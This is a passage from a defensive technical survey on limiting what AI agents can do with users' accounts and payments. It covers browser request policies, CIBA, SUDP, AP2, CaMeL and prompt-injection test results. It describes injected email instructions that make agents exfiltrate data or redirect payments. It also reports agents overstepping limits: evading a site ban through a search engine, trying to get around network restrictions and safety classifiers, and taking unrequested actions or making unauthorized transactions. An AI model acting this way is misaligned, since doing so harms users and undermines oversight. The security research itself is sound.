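Chrome limits the websites that Gemini can use for a task. Parker describes a component, isolated from untrusted web content, that decides which sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type. These limits can stop an agent that is using the portal from opening Mara's bank, but they can't allow an invoice download and forbid a change of address on the same site.

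Rules about clicks don't solve this either, because a click at the same point on the screen can open a message or delete it. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) also found that an agent can get around a ban on one action. When blocked from going directly to the website Hacker News, the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that checks the HTTP requests a page sends:

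1. The website's developers, or a third party that users trust, write an *agent sitemap*, which matches requests to actions. On GitLab, for example, a `POST` request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key to the account.
2. They write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition.
3. The user describes a task, and a language model selects the policies it needs. The model sees only the task and the policies, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user then confirms it.
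4. The extension checks each request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that the policies don't permit.

An entry for Mara's portal might look like this:

```json
{"semantic_action": "ViewInvoice",
 "description": "Open one invoice as a PDF",
 "url": "https://portal.supplier.example/invoices/*",
 "method": "GET",
 "body": {}}
```

Unlike a credential proxy, the extension doesn't replace any secret. It checks requests inside the browser, so it doesn't need an extra certificate.

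Some conditions depend on a value that isn't in the request. To enforce a 50-dollar limit on Amazon, ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page and stores it until the browser sends the order. An agent could still place two orders of 49 dollars each, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. In each category, all three models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time. They were less reliable when a policy also needed a value, such as a price limit. On 32 shopping tasks of this kind, the models got everything right 26 to 31 times, so the user's check in step 3 matters.

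To test the blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that acted like an agent already under an attacker's control. The scripts attempted actions such as deleting GitLab projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. This shows that the extension catches forbidden requests even if the model is completely compromised. But every script needed an action the policies didn't allow, and an attack like GitLost, which leaked data through a permitted comment, would have succeeded. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

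The extension added little time. A test with 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the length of the sitemap.

### The work of mapping a website

The sitemap is the harder part to create. The researchers wrote theirs by hand for 51 of GitLab's project operations. GitLab is open source, so anyone can look up in its code which request triggers which operation. Mara's supplier doesn't publish its code, so an outsider would have to click through the portal and record the requests, and would probably miss the rare ones.

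According to Meng and colleagues, ceLLMate "falls back to the status quo" when a sitemap is incomplete or wrong. This suggests that a request the sitemap doesn't list goes through as it would in an ordinary browser. A redesign of the portal could create new gaps in the sitemap without anyone noticing. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSocket messages.

Meng and colleagues expect website owners to write and maintain sitemaps, and expect this to take about as much effort as documenting an API. They consider this more realistic than waiting for every website to offer an MCP server. Large shops might do it to protect their customers, but a supplier that never built an API has little reason to write a sitemap.

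A short list of permitted addresses would suit Mara better. The developer could allow the login, the list of invoices, the downloads and the files those pages need to load, and block everything else. The agent might stop working when the portal changes, but it would not be able to reach a new feature at an unlisted address.

### How banks replaced screen scraping

Banks and their customers faced a similar problem long before language models. Account aggregators, which show all of a customer's accounts in one place, asked customers for their bank passwords and stored them. The aggregators' software logged in as the customer and copied the balances from the pages, a method called screen scraping. A service that only needed to read balances held a password that often gave it much more access. Banks had trouble distinguishing the software's visits from those of the customer or a thief, and a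 page redesign could suddenly break the software.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment accounts and start payments with her consent, even if the company had no contract with the bank. Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 required these companies to identify themselves to the bank, and many banks built APIs for this access. The customer typically approves access with her bank, much as on an OAuth consent screen, so the company doesn't have to store her password.

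Banks had little commercial reason to help their competitors, so the law had to require them to give access to accounts, with a licensing system to control who could connect. Mara's developer could use this access through a licensed company to check whether the 240 euros had left her account. The directive covers only payment accounts, so it doesn't help with the supplier's portal.

The United States has not settled its rules on access to financial data. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished a rule on how banks must provide it. The rule prohibited banks from charging other companies for access. Banks sued, and a year later a federal judge stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while it worked on a new version.

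*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. The Trump administration was reviewing the proposal in early August, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo* (Ward, 2026) still described the proposal as forthcoming on 1 September. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue once they see the fees.

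Many large American banks already offer APIs under contracts with aggregators, so the new rule probably won't decide whether such APIs exist, but it could affect who uses them. If access through an API costs more than scraping, some companies will have a reason to go back to logging in with customers' bank passwords, and agents that can operate any website would make that easier.

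## Approval bound to a single operation

Something outside the model has to confirm that Mara wants to pay this supplier 240 euros, whether her agent reaches the bank through an API or a browser. The developer can have a program ask her, but her approval has to be tied to the amount and the account number. Otherwise, the system could show her one payment and then let the agent make another.

### A prompt on the user's phone

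Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application request approval from a user who isn't currently using it. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define it as an addition to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. If Mara's bank supported CIBA, a payment would go like this:

1. The agent tells the developer's server that it wants to pay the invoice. The server sends the bank a request that identifies Mara and includes a scope and a short message.
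2. The bank replies with an identifier for the request and prompts Mara on her phone.
3. Mara reads the message and approves.
4. The server gets an access token. It can ask the bank every few seconds whether the token is ready, wait for a notice, or have the bank send the token to an address the developer registered.
5. The server uses the token to make the payment.

The main fields of the request in step 1 might be:

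```text
scope           = openid payments
login_hint      = mara@example.com
binding_message = Pay 240 EUR to Supplier Ltd
```

The bank shows Mara the last line, but the scope in the first line determines what the token permits. Suppose a manipulated agent gets the server to send this request, waits for Mara's approval, and then asks for a transfer of 2,400 euros to an attacker. The `payments` scope covers that transfer too, and CIBA doesn't require the bank to compare the transfer with the message Mara saw.

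The message instead helps the user tell which request she is approving. Fernandez and colleagues make it optional and suggest a short random code, such as `W4SCT`, that appears on both devices. ConnectID (2026), a profile of CIBA for sharing identity details, requires a message that states the request's purpose in readable language. This makes the prompt better, but a separate part of the request determines which details the application receives.

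In the specification's sample response, the bank returns a refresh token and a bearer token that lasts two minutes. The refresh token would outlast Mara's approval of this one payment. It is optional, so a bank that uses CIBA for payments should leave it out.

The developer could also send the structured payment object from Rich Authorization Requests, which the bank can compare with the transfer. CIBA allows extensions to add fields to the request, but providers are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognize, so the developer has to check first that the bank supports the object. A bank that doesn't support it could still prompt Mara and issue a token for the whole `payments` scope.

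### How SUDP works

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which Yu and colleagues propose, works with a bank that offers only an ordinary API key. A program called the *custodian* stores the key outside the agent runtime and adds it to the API call, as a credential proxy does. Unlike the proxies described earlier, the custodian can't decrypt the key until Mara approves an exact description of the operation.

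The user approves with a passkey, a credential stored on their phone or a security key. The device signs a request after the user provides a fingerprint or PIN, and the private key never leaves the device. SUDP also requires a passkey extension called PRF, which computes a secret value from a number sent to the device. The same passkey and number always produce the same value, and nobody can compute it without the passkey.

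During set-up, the custodian encrypts Mara's stored secrets with a random key. Her phone uses the PRF value to derive a second key, the wrapping key, and sends it to the custodian, which uses it to encrypt the random key. The custodian then erases both keys from memory, so it can't decrypt the database.

When the agent wants to make a payment:

1. The agent makes an ordinary API call with a placeholder where the bank key should be. Software outside the runtime turns the call into a structured description of the operation.
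2. The custodian generates a random value that works only once and sends it to Mara's phone with the description.
3. The phone displays the operation. If Mara approves, the passkey signs a hash of the description and the random value. The same fingerprint check also gives the phone the wrapping key.
4. The phone sends the description, the random value, the signature and the wrapping key to the custodian over an encrypted channel. The agent can pass the message along, but can't open it.
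5. The custodian marks the random value as used, checks that the approval hasn't expired, recalculates the hash from the description it received, and verifies the signature.
6. If everything matches, the custodian decrypts the bank key, makes the call and gives the agent the bank's response.

The value that the passkey signs is:

β = H(DS_bind ‖ r ‖ H(o))

and the signature is:

σ = Sig(sk, β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
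|---|---|
| o | The description of the operation |
| H | A hash function, in this case SHA-256 |
| r | The random value that works only once |
| DS_bind | A fixed label that stops anyone from reusing a hash made for another purpose |
| ‖ | Joining two pieces of data end to end |
| β | The resulting hash, which ties the approval to o and r |
| sk | The private key of Mara's passkey |
| Sig | The function that signs β with sk |
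| σ | The signature |

When Mara logs in to a website with a passkey, the passkey signs a random number from the website. With SUDP, the passkey signs β instead, so she doesn't need a new kind of device, although her passkey has to support the PRF extension.

### The payment, and a changed account number

For Mara's invoice, o might look like this:

```json
{
  "act": {
    "type": "use",
    "target": "mara-bank-key",
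    "scope": {
      "method": "POST",
      "url": "https://bank.example/payments",
      "amount": "240.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payee": "Supplier Ltd",
      "iban": "DE02100100109307118603"
    }
  },
  "bind": {"redeemer": "mara-custodian", "recipient": null},
  "valid": {"expiry": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z", "multiplicity": 1}
}
```

`target` identifies the stored secret, and `redeemer` identifies the custodian that may use it. `recipient` matters only when Mara wants to move a secret, for example to a new phone. `multiplicity` is the number of times the custodian may carry out the operation.

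Mara checks the amount and the account number on her phone and approves. Suppose a manipulated agent then gets a copy of her signature and sends it to the custodian with the attacker's account number. Call the changed description o′. The custodian calculates:

β′ = H(DS_bind ‖ r ‖ H(o′))

Because o′ differs from o, β′ differs from β. Mara's signature is valid only for β, so verification fails and the custodian never decrypts the bank key. The agent also lacks the wrapping key, which Mara's phone sent only in encrypted form. Resending the original approval also fails, because the custodian has already marked r as used.

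The phone and the custodian have to write o exactly the same way. If one writes `240.00` and the other `240.0`, the hashes will differ and a genuine payment will fail. It would be worse if two different payments produced the same text. For example, software that joined the fields without separators would write both payee 12 with amount 3 and payee 1 with amount 23 as `123`. An attacker could then swap one payment for the other without changing the hash.

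The signature doesn't help if the account number is already wrong when Mara sees it. If the invoice contains the attacker's number, her phone will display that number, and she has to notice that it's wrong.

### Seven properties and how the authors prove six

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and rate SUDP and ten other designs on them. The last column of this table counts the others that received full marks:

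| Property | Requirement | SUDP | Others, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every executed operation traces back to the user's approval | Yes | 2 |
| Operation binding | An approval works only for the operation it describes | Yes | 0 |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved number of uses or time limit | Yes | 0 |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the secret | Yes | 2 |
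| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the database doesn't reveal the secret | Yes | 1 |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory doesn't reveal the secret | Only with special hardware | 0 |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period doesn't work in another | Yes, if the provider revokes old secrets | 0 |

The proofs cover every property except the one about the custodian's memory. They assume that attackers can't break the standard cryptography, that the channel from the phone to the custodian is private, and that the custodian runs honestly, keeps its record of used values intact and erases old keys. They also assume that the operation's description is complete, that the phone displays it faithfully, and that the agent can't influence the call after Mara approves it.

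Under these assumptions, the chance that an attacker gets the custodian to accept an operation Mara never approved, or to accept one random value twice, is at most:

N · ε_sig + ε_cr + q² / 2^λ

N is the number of passkeys, ε_sig the chance of forging a signature, ε_cr the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, q the number of requests, and λ the length of r in bits. With a million requests and a 128-bit r, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The display or the custodian's software is far more likely to fail than the cryptography. The proofs were done by hand, and checking them with automated tools remains future work.

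The comparison is less convincing than the proofs because the authors chose the properties and rated their own design. No other design in the table fully satisfies operation binding. But the comparison would have been a harder test if it had included Rich Authorization Requests and the payment confirmations that banks already use, which the paper describes as the closest existing approach.

SUDP adds very little computing time. Over 100 runs, a direct call with an API key took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through SUDP took 1.21. All the programs ran on one machine and software imitated the passkey, so these figures leave out network delays, the time a real passkey takes, and the time Mara needs to find her phone and read the prompt. Mara's part could take 20 seconds, which would make the extra 0.76 milliseconds negligible.

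### The custodian, the display and the description

The custodian has to hold the bank key in memory while it makes the call. An intruder who controls the custodian at that moment can copy the key and Mara's other secrets, because SUDP encrypts all her secrets together and decrypts them all for each operation. If she has several passkeys, the default design also exposes their wrapping keys. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in a trusted execution environment to protect its memory.

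The display needs just as much protection. A passkey signs whatever value it receives, and its fingerprint prompt normally shows a website's name, not the payment details. Mara therefore depends on the app or page that displays o to see what she is approving. If the agent controls the browser where she approves payments, it could show her the supplier's account number while her passkey signs a hash of a different operation.

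An incomplete description can also mislead Mara. SUDP's description includes a hash of the request body, which prevents later changes, but she can't tell from the hash what the body contains. Suppose the bank's API has an optional field that repeats a payment every month. If the agent sets that field and the phone doesn't display it, she will think she is approving one payment.

The description o has to contain the account number itself. If it contains only "Supplier Ltd" and the bank looks up the number in Mara's address book, an agent that can edit the address book can redirect the payment after she approves it.

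Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also prepare an operation and carry it out after the approval has lapsed, or repeat one because it never learned the outcome. A short expiry time helps with the first problem, for example when the supplier sends a corrected invoice an hour later. The second can arise when the bank makes the payment but its response gets lost. Mara's approval allowed one use, so the custodian can't try again. It should check whether the money has left her account before asking her to approve another payment.

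Mara also needs a backup passkey, because without any of her enrolled passkeys nobody can decrypt the stored secrets. Losing an API key this way is only an inconvenience, since she can get a new one from the bank.

### Standing grants

Some uses of a secret don't justify a prompt. For example, the agent may use the key for its model provider hundreds of times an hour. SUDP allows *standing grants*, in which Mara sets `multiplicity` to infinity and approves any number of uses until the grant expires. Yu and colleagues suggest them for frequent, low-risk operations such as reading an inbox.

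Until the grant expires, the agent can repeat these operations without Mara seeing them. Reading an inbox may not be low-risk either, because it can contain password-reset links. A standing grant for one supplier's invoices would be much safer, but the custodian would have to enforce that limit.

A standing grant also appears to weaken the protection against a stolen database. To act while Mara is asleep, the custodian must keep her wrapping key with its record of the grant. A thief who copied the database and that record could decrypt her secrets. The paper's proof for storage breaches covers only theft of the database, before Mara has approved anything. A developer could keep the record only in memory, but a restart would then end the grant and Mara would have to approve it again.

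### Payments that the payment side can check

With SUDP, the key still permits any payment the bank's API allows. If the bank checks the approval, nobody has to store such a key.

Banks in the EU already do this for many online payments under a rule called dynamic linking. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. If Mara's developer starts the 240-euro transfer through a licensed payment company, her bank can show her the details in its own app and refuse a transfer to anyone else. This is probably her best option, since neither the developer nor the agent needs credentials for her account. The rule has exceptions, such as payments to payees she has marked as trusted, so she should be careful about whom she marks.

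For purchases at an online checkout, Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the current specification. Suppose Mara's supplier supports it and she wants two licences for 240 euros:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the supplier signs a record of the items and the price.
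2. The agent sends the details to a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. Mara sees the items and the price there and approves them.
3. Her approval produces two signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and the payment mandate covers how she will pay. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed record.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that manages her card. That company checks it and returns a payment credential for this checkout.
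5. The agent gives the supplier the credential and the checkout mandate. The supplier compares the hash with its own record, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.

An injected instruction could make the agent take the credential to an attacker's shop, and that shop could skip its own check. The payment processor should still reject the credential because it belongs to a different checkout. A stolen credential is much less useful to a thief than an API key stolen from SUDP's custodian. The mandates and receipts also give Mara and the supplier evidence if they later disagree about what she ordered.

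AP2 can also work while the user is away. Mara could sign *open* mandates that let the agent buy two licences once the price falls below 100 euros each. These contain her conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the supplier and the payment companies check them against her conditions. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant that isn't sure what Mara wants can require her to return and confirm.

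The agent can choose any purchase that meets the conditions, so a manipulated agent could choose a poor one. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, which should prevent it from buying the same thing twice. But a manipulated agent can break this rule, so the payment company should keep its own record of used mandates.

Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, introduced in September 2025 for purchases in ChatGPT, are simpler. The agent's application gets a token instead of the card number, and Stripe limits the token to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time. An attacker can't use a stolen token at his own shop. The limits don't specify the goods, so a manipulated agent could still order the wrong licences from the right supplier. AP2's hash also covers the contents of the basket.

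According to AP2's documentation, the initial version supports cards and similar methods, with real-time bank transfers planned for later, so AP2 may not help yet if the supplier wants a transfer. The business and the agent's platform must also both support it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for agents that shop, can carry AP2's mandates, but activates them only when both offer the feature.

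Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the payment specifications. The group is also working from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify it as evidence. Developers building on version 0.2 can expect changes.

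### Too many prompts

All these designs depend on Mara reading what she approves. On an ordinary day, her agent might record four invoices, send one query and make one payment. At 15 seconds each, approving all six operations separately would take her a minute and a half. If the agent had to open 200 old messages to explain a price increase, approving each one would take 50 minutes, and she would probably stop reading long before the end.

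Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA prompts can't keep up with autonomous agents. That seems right for long searches, but they don't measure it, and the problem matters little for someone who pays a few invoices a week. Yu and colleagues list the overhead of approvals under realistic workloads as an open question. The MiniScope simulation described earlier gives a rough idea of how often an agent might ask for approval, but it didn't test whether real users would read the requests.

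Attackers can exploit prompts too. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login prompts on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. To guard against this, CIBA can require the user to give the application a code before the bank will send a prompt. The application must ask for the code each time and must not store it. This stops strangers from sending Mara prompts, but it doesn't suit an agent that works when she isn't there to give it the code.

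One way to reduce the number of prompts is to approve several operations together. SUDP allows this by replacing H(o) in the formula with a hash of an ordered list:

β = H(DS_bind ‖ r ‖ H(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ))

If Mara has ten invoices to pay, she can review them in one list and approve them all with one fingerprint scan. The custodian still checks every payment, and the agent can't change an amount or add a payee afterwards. Batch approval therefore limits the agent much more tightly than a standing grant does.

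The disadvantage of batching is that Mara may check each payment less carefully. A wrong account number is easier to miss among ten than on its own. If she notices it, she can't approve the other nine with the same signature, so the agent has to propose a new list. The agent also has to know every operation in advance, so batching doesn't work for a search in which each result determines the next step.

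Other systems try to avoid unnecessary prompts. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, which applies the user's saved rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can prompt her. Prudentia helps the agent choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Both could help with searches, but a saved rule for payments should cover the account number as well as the supplier's name. Mara could then approve regular suppliers' invoices in a monthly batch and get a separate prompt whenever an account number is new.

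## What a manipulated agent can still do

Suppose Mara's developer has followed all the advice so far. A vault stores her Google tokens, a program outside the runtime adds them to requests, and the agent never receives her password. Then a supplier's email arrives with a hidden instruction to find her client contracts and send them to a stranger. The agent doesn't need a token to do this. It calls one tool to get the contracts and another to send them, and both work as the developer intended.

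This is the main objection to credential separation. An attacker usually wants the contracts or the money rather than the token.

As with GitLost, the harm comes from combining permissions that are reasonable separately. Mara's agent has to read old mail to explain a price increase and send mail to query an invoice, but with both permissions, an attacker can use one message to make it send him the rest of the mailbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an inbox is both a target to protect and a source of hostile instructions, so permission to read mail exposes the agent to both the attacker's text and the data he wants. The agent can also send data out through a calendar invitation or an ordinary web request.

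### How often injected instructions work

A widely used test of this is *AgentDojo* (2024), which began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. It simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. In a typical test, the agent has to pay a bill that contains an instruction to transfer money elsewhere. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code then checks the simulated bank for the transfer, so no model has to judge the outcome. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request, because a model too weak to make a transfer would otherwise look resistant to the attack.

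*AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, and newer models resist the attacks in most public tests of this kind. Two developers now therefore report results on harder attacks, which people found in competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses 1,810 from two rounds of the competition. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against Shade, an automated Gray Swan attacker that improves with practice.

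| Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's set of 1,130 | No | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic's set of 1,130 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI's set of 1,810 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI's set of 1,810 | No | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 |
| Shade, 40 coding scenarios | Yes, by practising on earlier models | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% of attempts, at least one in 13 scenarios |
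| Shade, 14 computer-use scenarios | Yes, on the test scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% of attempts, at least one in 1 scenario |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did noticeably worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's. Anthropic also turned off its extra safeguards for Claude, while OpenAI left Astra's on.

Shade made 200 attempts in each coding scenario, or 8,000 in total. About 45 succeeded, which is a low rate, but they were spread over a third of the scenarios. Anthropic can add probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, in 4 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in a separate browser test. The headline may be right about that test, but the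 same model's coding results show that prompt injection is still a problem elsewhere.

The rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. OpenAI had human testers and its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, try the same scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. A model that resists human attackers may still be vulnerable to a good automated one.

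Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. But they can send the same message to many people. If it worked 0.2% of the time, as the fixed attacks did against Opus 5, sending it once to each of 10,000 similar agents would succeed about 20 times. These attacks succeed less often against better models, but developers still have to plan for a successful one.

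### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its permissions when nobody is attacking it. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses and were aimed at completing the user's task. Telling an agent not to use an account therefore isn't enough if the runtime contains a way to access it.

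A permission can also allow more than the user wants done. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers removed the sentence stating the authorized scope from the prompt. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. All of those actions were within its permissions, so a permission check alone would have allowed them.

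Telling the agent when to ask the user first helps, but not reliably. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which deliberately used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, a written policy on when to ask cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy is text that the model reads, so the model can still ignore it. A bank's requirement that Mara approve a payment doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

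### Keeping private data away from outgoing messages

The most dependable defence against leaks is never to give one agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out at the same time. Mail contains both private data and untrusted text, so the developer of an agent that reads mail has to remove its ability to send information out.

Mara could use two agents. One searches her mailbox and shows her the answer, but its sandbox has no network access apart from the search tool, so an injected instruction that takes over this agent can't make it send her contracts to anyone. The other writes to suppliers and sees only the forwarded invoice and whatever Mara types, so it has no access to the contracts even if an injected instruction takes it over.

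The split means Mara has to do some of the work herself. If she asks for last quarter's invoices to go to her accountant, the first agent can find them, but she has to attach them to a message. The split also doesn't stop attacks that need no outgoing message. For example, the first agent could give her a false answer, or it could destroy the invoices if its search tool could also delete mail.

### Tracking where each value came from

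CaMeL is a design that lets an agent do some tasks involving both private mail and an outgoing message. One language model plans the task without reading any mail. Another reads the mail but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a set of rules.

Suppose Mara asks the agent to send her accountant the total of last year's invoice. The first model might write this plan:

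```python
invoice = find_invoice("Supplier Ltd", 2025)
total = read_number(invoice, "total")
send_mail(contacts["accountant"], total)
```

`read_number` passes the invoice to the second model and accepts only a number back. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it has these records:

| Value | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Mara's request and her contacts | An email can't supply a recipient |
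| Total | The supplier's invoice | Only a recipient named by Mara may receive it |

The message goes out because both values satisfy the rules. An instruction in the invoice to copy in a stranger has no effect, because it never reaches the model that writes the plan. But the invoice can still cause the second model to return the wrong total, which the accountant would then receive.

Restricting an answer to a number or a "yes" doesn't always make it safe. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is ready for release. The answer contains almost no information, but it can determine whether confidential data leaves the company. The system therefore also has to check that the source is authorized to make that decision.

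In its designers' 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap could be larger when the agent has to follow instructions it finds while working on a task. If Mara says, "Do what my accountant asks in her latest email", the planning model can't write the plan because it can't read the email. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions, so it should be a harder test for designs like this.

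The restrictions can also build up. If the agent summarizes mail from 30 people, the summary depends on all 30 sources, and a strict rule might forbid sending it to any of them. Someone then has to approve an exception. Allowing restricted text to go to a new recipient is called *declassification*, and allowing a less trusted source to influence a protected decision is called *endorsement*. If Mara has to approve exceptions often, she may stop reading the requests first, as with the prompts in the previous section.

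Zhou and Zhang describe several related systems. Fides tracks confidentiality and trustworthiness as the agent works. multi-CaMeL extends the original CaMeL design to several agents by sending trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels. When a rule blocks a step, APPA lets the agent continue in an isolated branch or recover in ways the policy permits. This could save some tasks that would otherwise fail, though the developer has to write the recovery rules.

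All of this work is wasted if a later program drops the restriction. Suppose Mara's rule permits sending a summary only to her accountant, but the developer's software translates it into a `gmail.send` token. Google checks the token correctly and delivers the summary to anyone, because the token doesn't include the recipient. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement like this:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The credentials and checks that implement the policy Mara approved must allow only what that policy permits. Here they also allow delivery to strangers, which the policy doesn't permit, so the program that holds the token has to check the recipient itself.

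### Limits across several calls

Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls. If Mara allows payments of up to 250 euros each, an agent can spend 2,500 euros in ten permitted payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting such totals as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

A limit on the total is easy to enforce if one program checks every payment, but harder when several agents share the work. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, each agent must reserve its purchase in a shared record before buying. Checking what remains of the limit and reserving it must be one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the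 same remaining purchase.

The same record has to cover retries. An identifier lets the provider recognize an exact repeat. After a timeout, though, an agent may make a new plan, split the order in two or use a different tool, and the new request won't have the old identifier. The safest response is to keep the money reserved until somebody finds out what happened to the first request, though Mara may have to wait.

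The program can also use the record to limit combinations of actions. For example, once the agent has read private mail, the program could stop it from sending anything for the rest of the session. This prevents more leaks than a limit on the number of messages, but it also blocks the harmless reply that Mara wanted after the search.

Agent-Sentry instead learns from earlier runs which sequences of actions are normal. It combines a classifier with fixed checks on sensitive values, and sends doubtful cases to a language model. According to Rashidi, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If that second rate held for Mara, she would lose about one legitimate task in 20. More than one in 20 of the otherwise successful attacks would also get past it, so it works better as an addition to fixed limits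 than as a replacement for them.

### Accounts and keys the agent obtains while working

An agent can also gain new permissions during a task. Suppose Mara's agent can't read a blurred scan, so it signs up for a receipt-reading service and gets an API key. She approved the sign-up, but nobody has checked what the key can do.

Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that approving a purchase should be separate from approving the use of what was bought. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated computer that can only read data. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A spending limit can't catch this, nor can it catch an agent that signs up for four free workers when it is allowed only one, or a refund that returns the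 money but leaves the credential working.

Their design adds several steps:

1. The agent proposes the purchase. A program called a broker checks the proposal, reserves the money and places the order.
2. The broker puts whatever the provider returns in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
3. Another component asks the provider what the new resource can actually do.
4. The system compares those abilities, together with everything the agent already has, with the user's limits.
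5. If they fit, the agent gets an opaque handle instead of the real credential. The broker checks each protected use again and issues a permit that works once.

Step 4 allows rules about combinations of abilities. A policy can let an agent either read sensitive data or publish outside the company, but not both. Each ability would pass if checked separately, but checking them together would stop Mara's agent, which can already read her mail, from gaining access to a public posting service.

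In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker and ran 18 cases. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Because these were prepared cases, the tests confirm that the rules work as written but can't measure how often the system would block real work.

In practice the system might block a lot, because it refuses to activate a resource if it can't establish what the resource can do. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from five sources and found that none alone provided all the information their design needs. Until providers publish more, a developer would have to write an adapter for each service or leave the new key in quarantine. Mara would find it much easier to ask the supplier for a better copy of the blurred scan.

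### What separation still prevents

The objection is right that separation doesn't stop a permitted request. If one email with a contract attached is all the attacker wants, hiding the token won't help Mara. It does make a large difference to what he can do next:

| What the attacker tries | Token in the agent runtime | Token outside the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Have the agent send a contract, which the rules permit | Works | Works |
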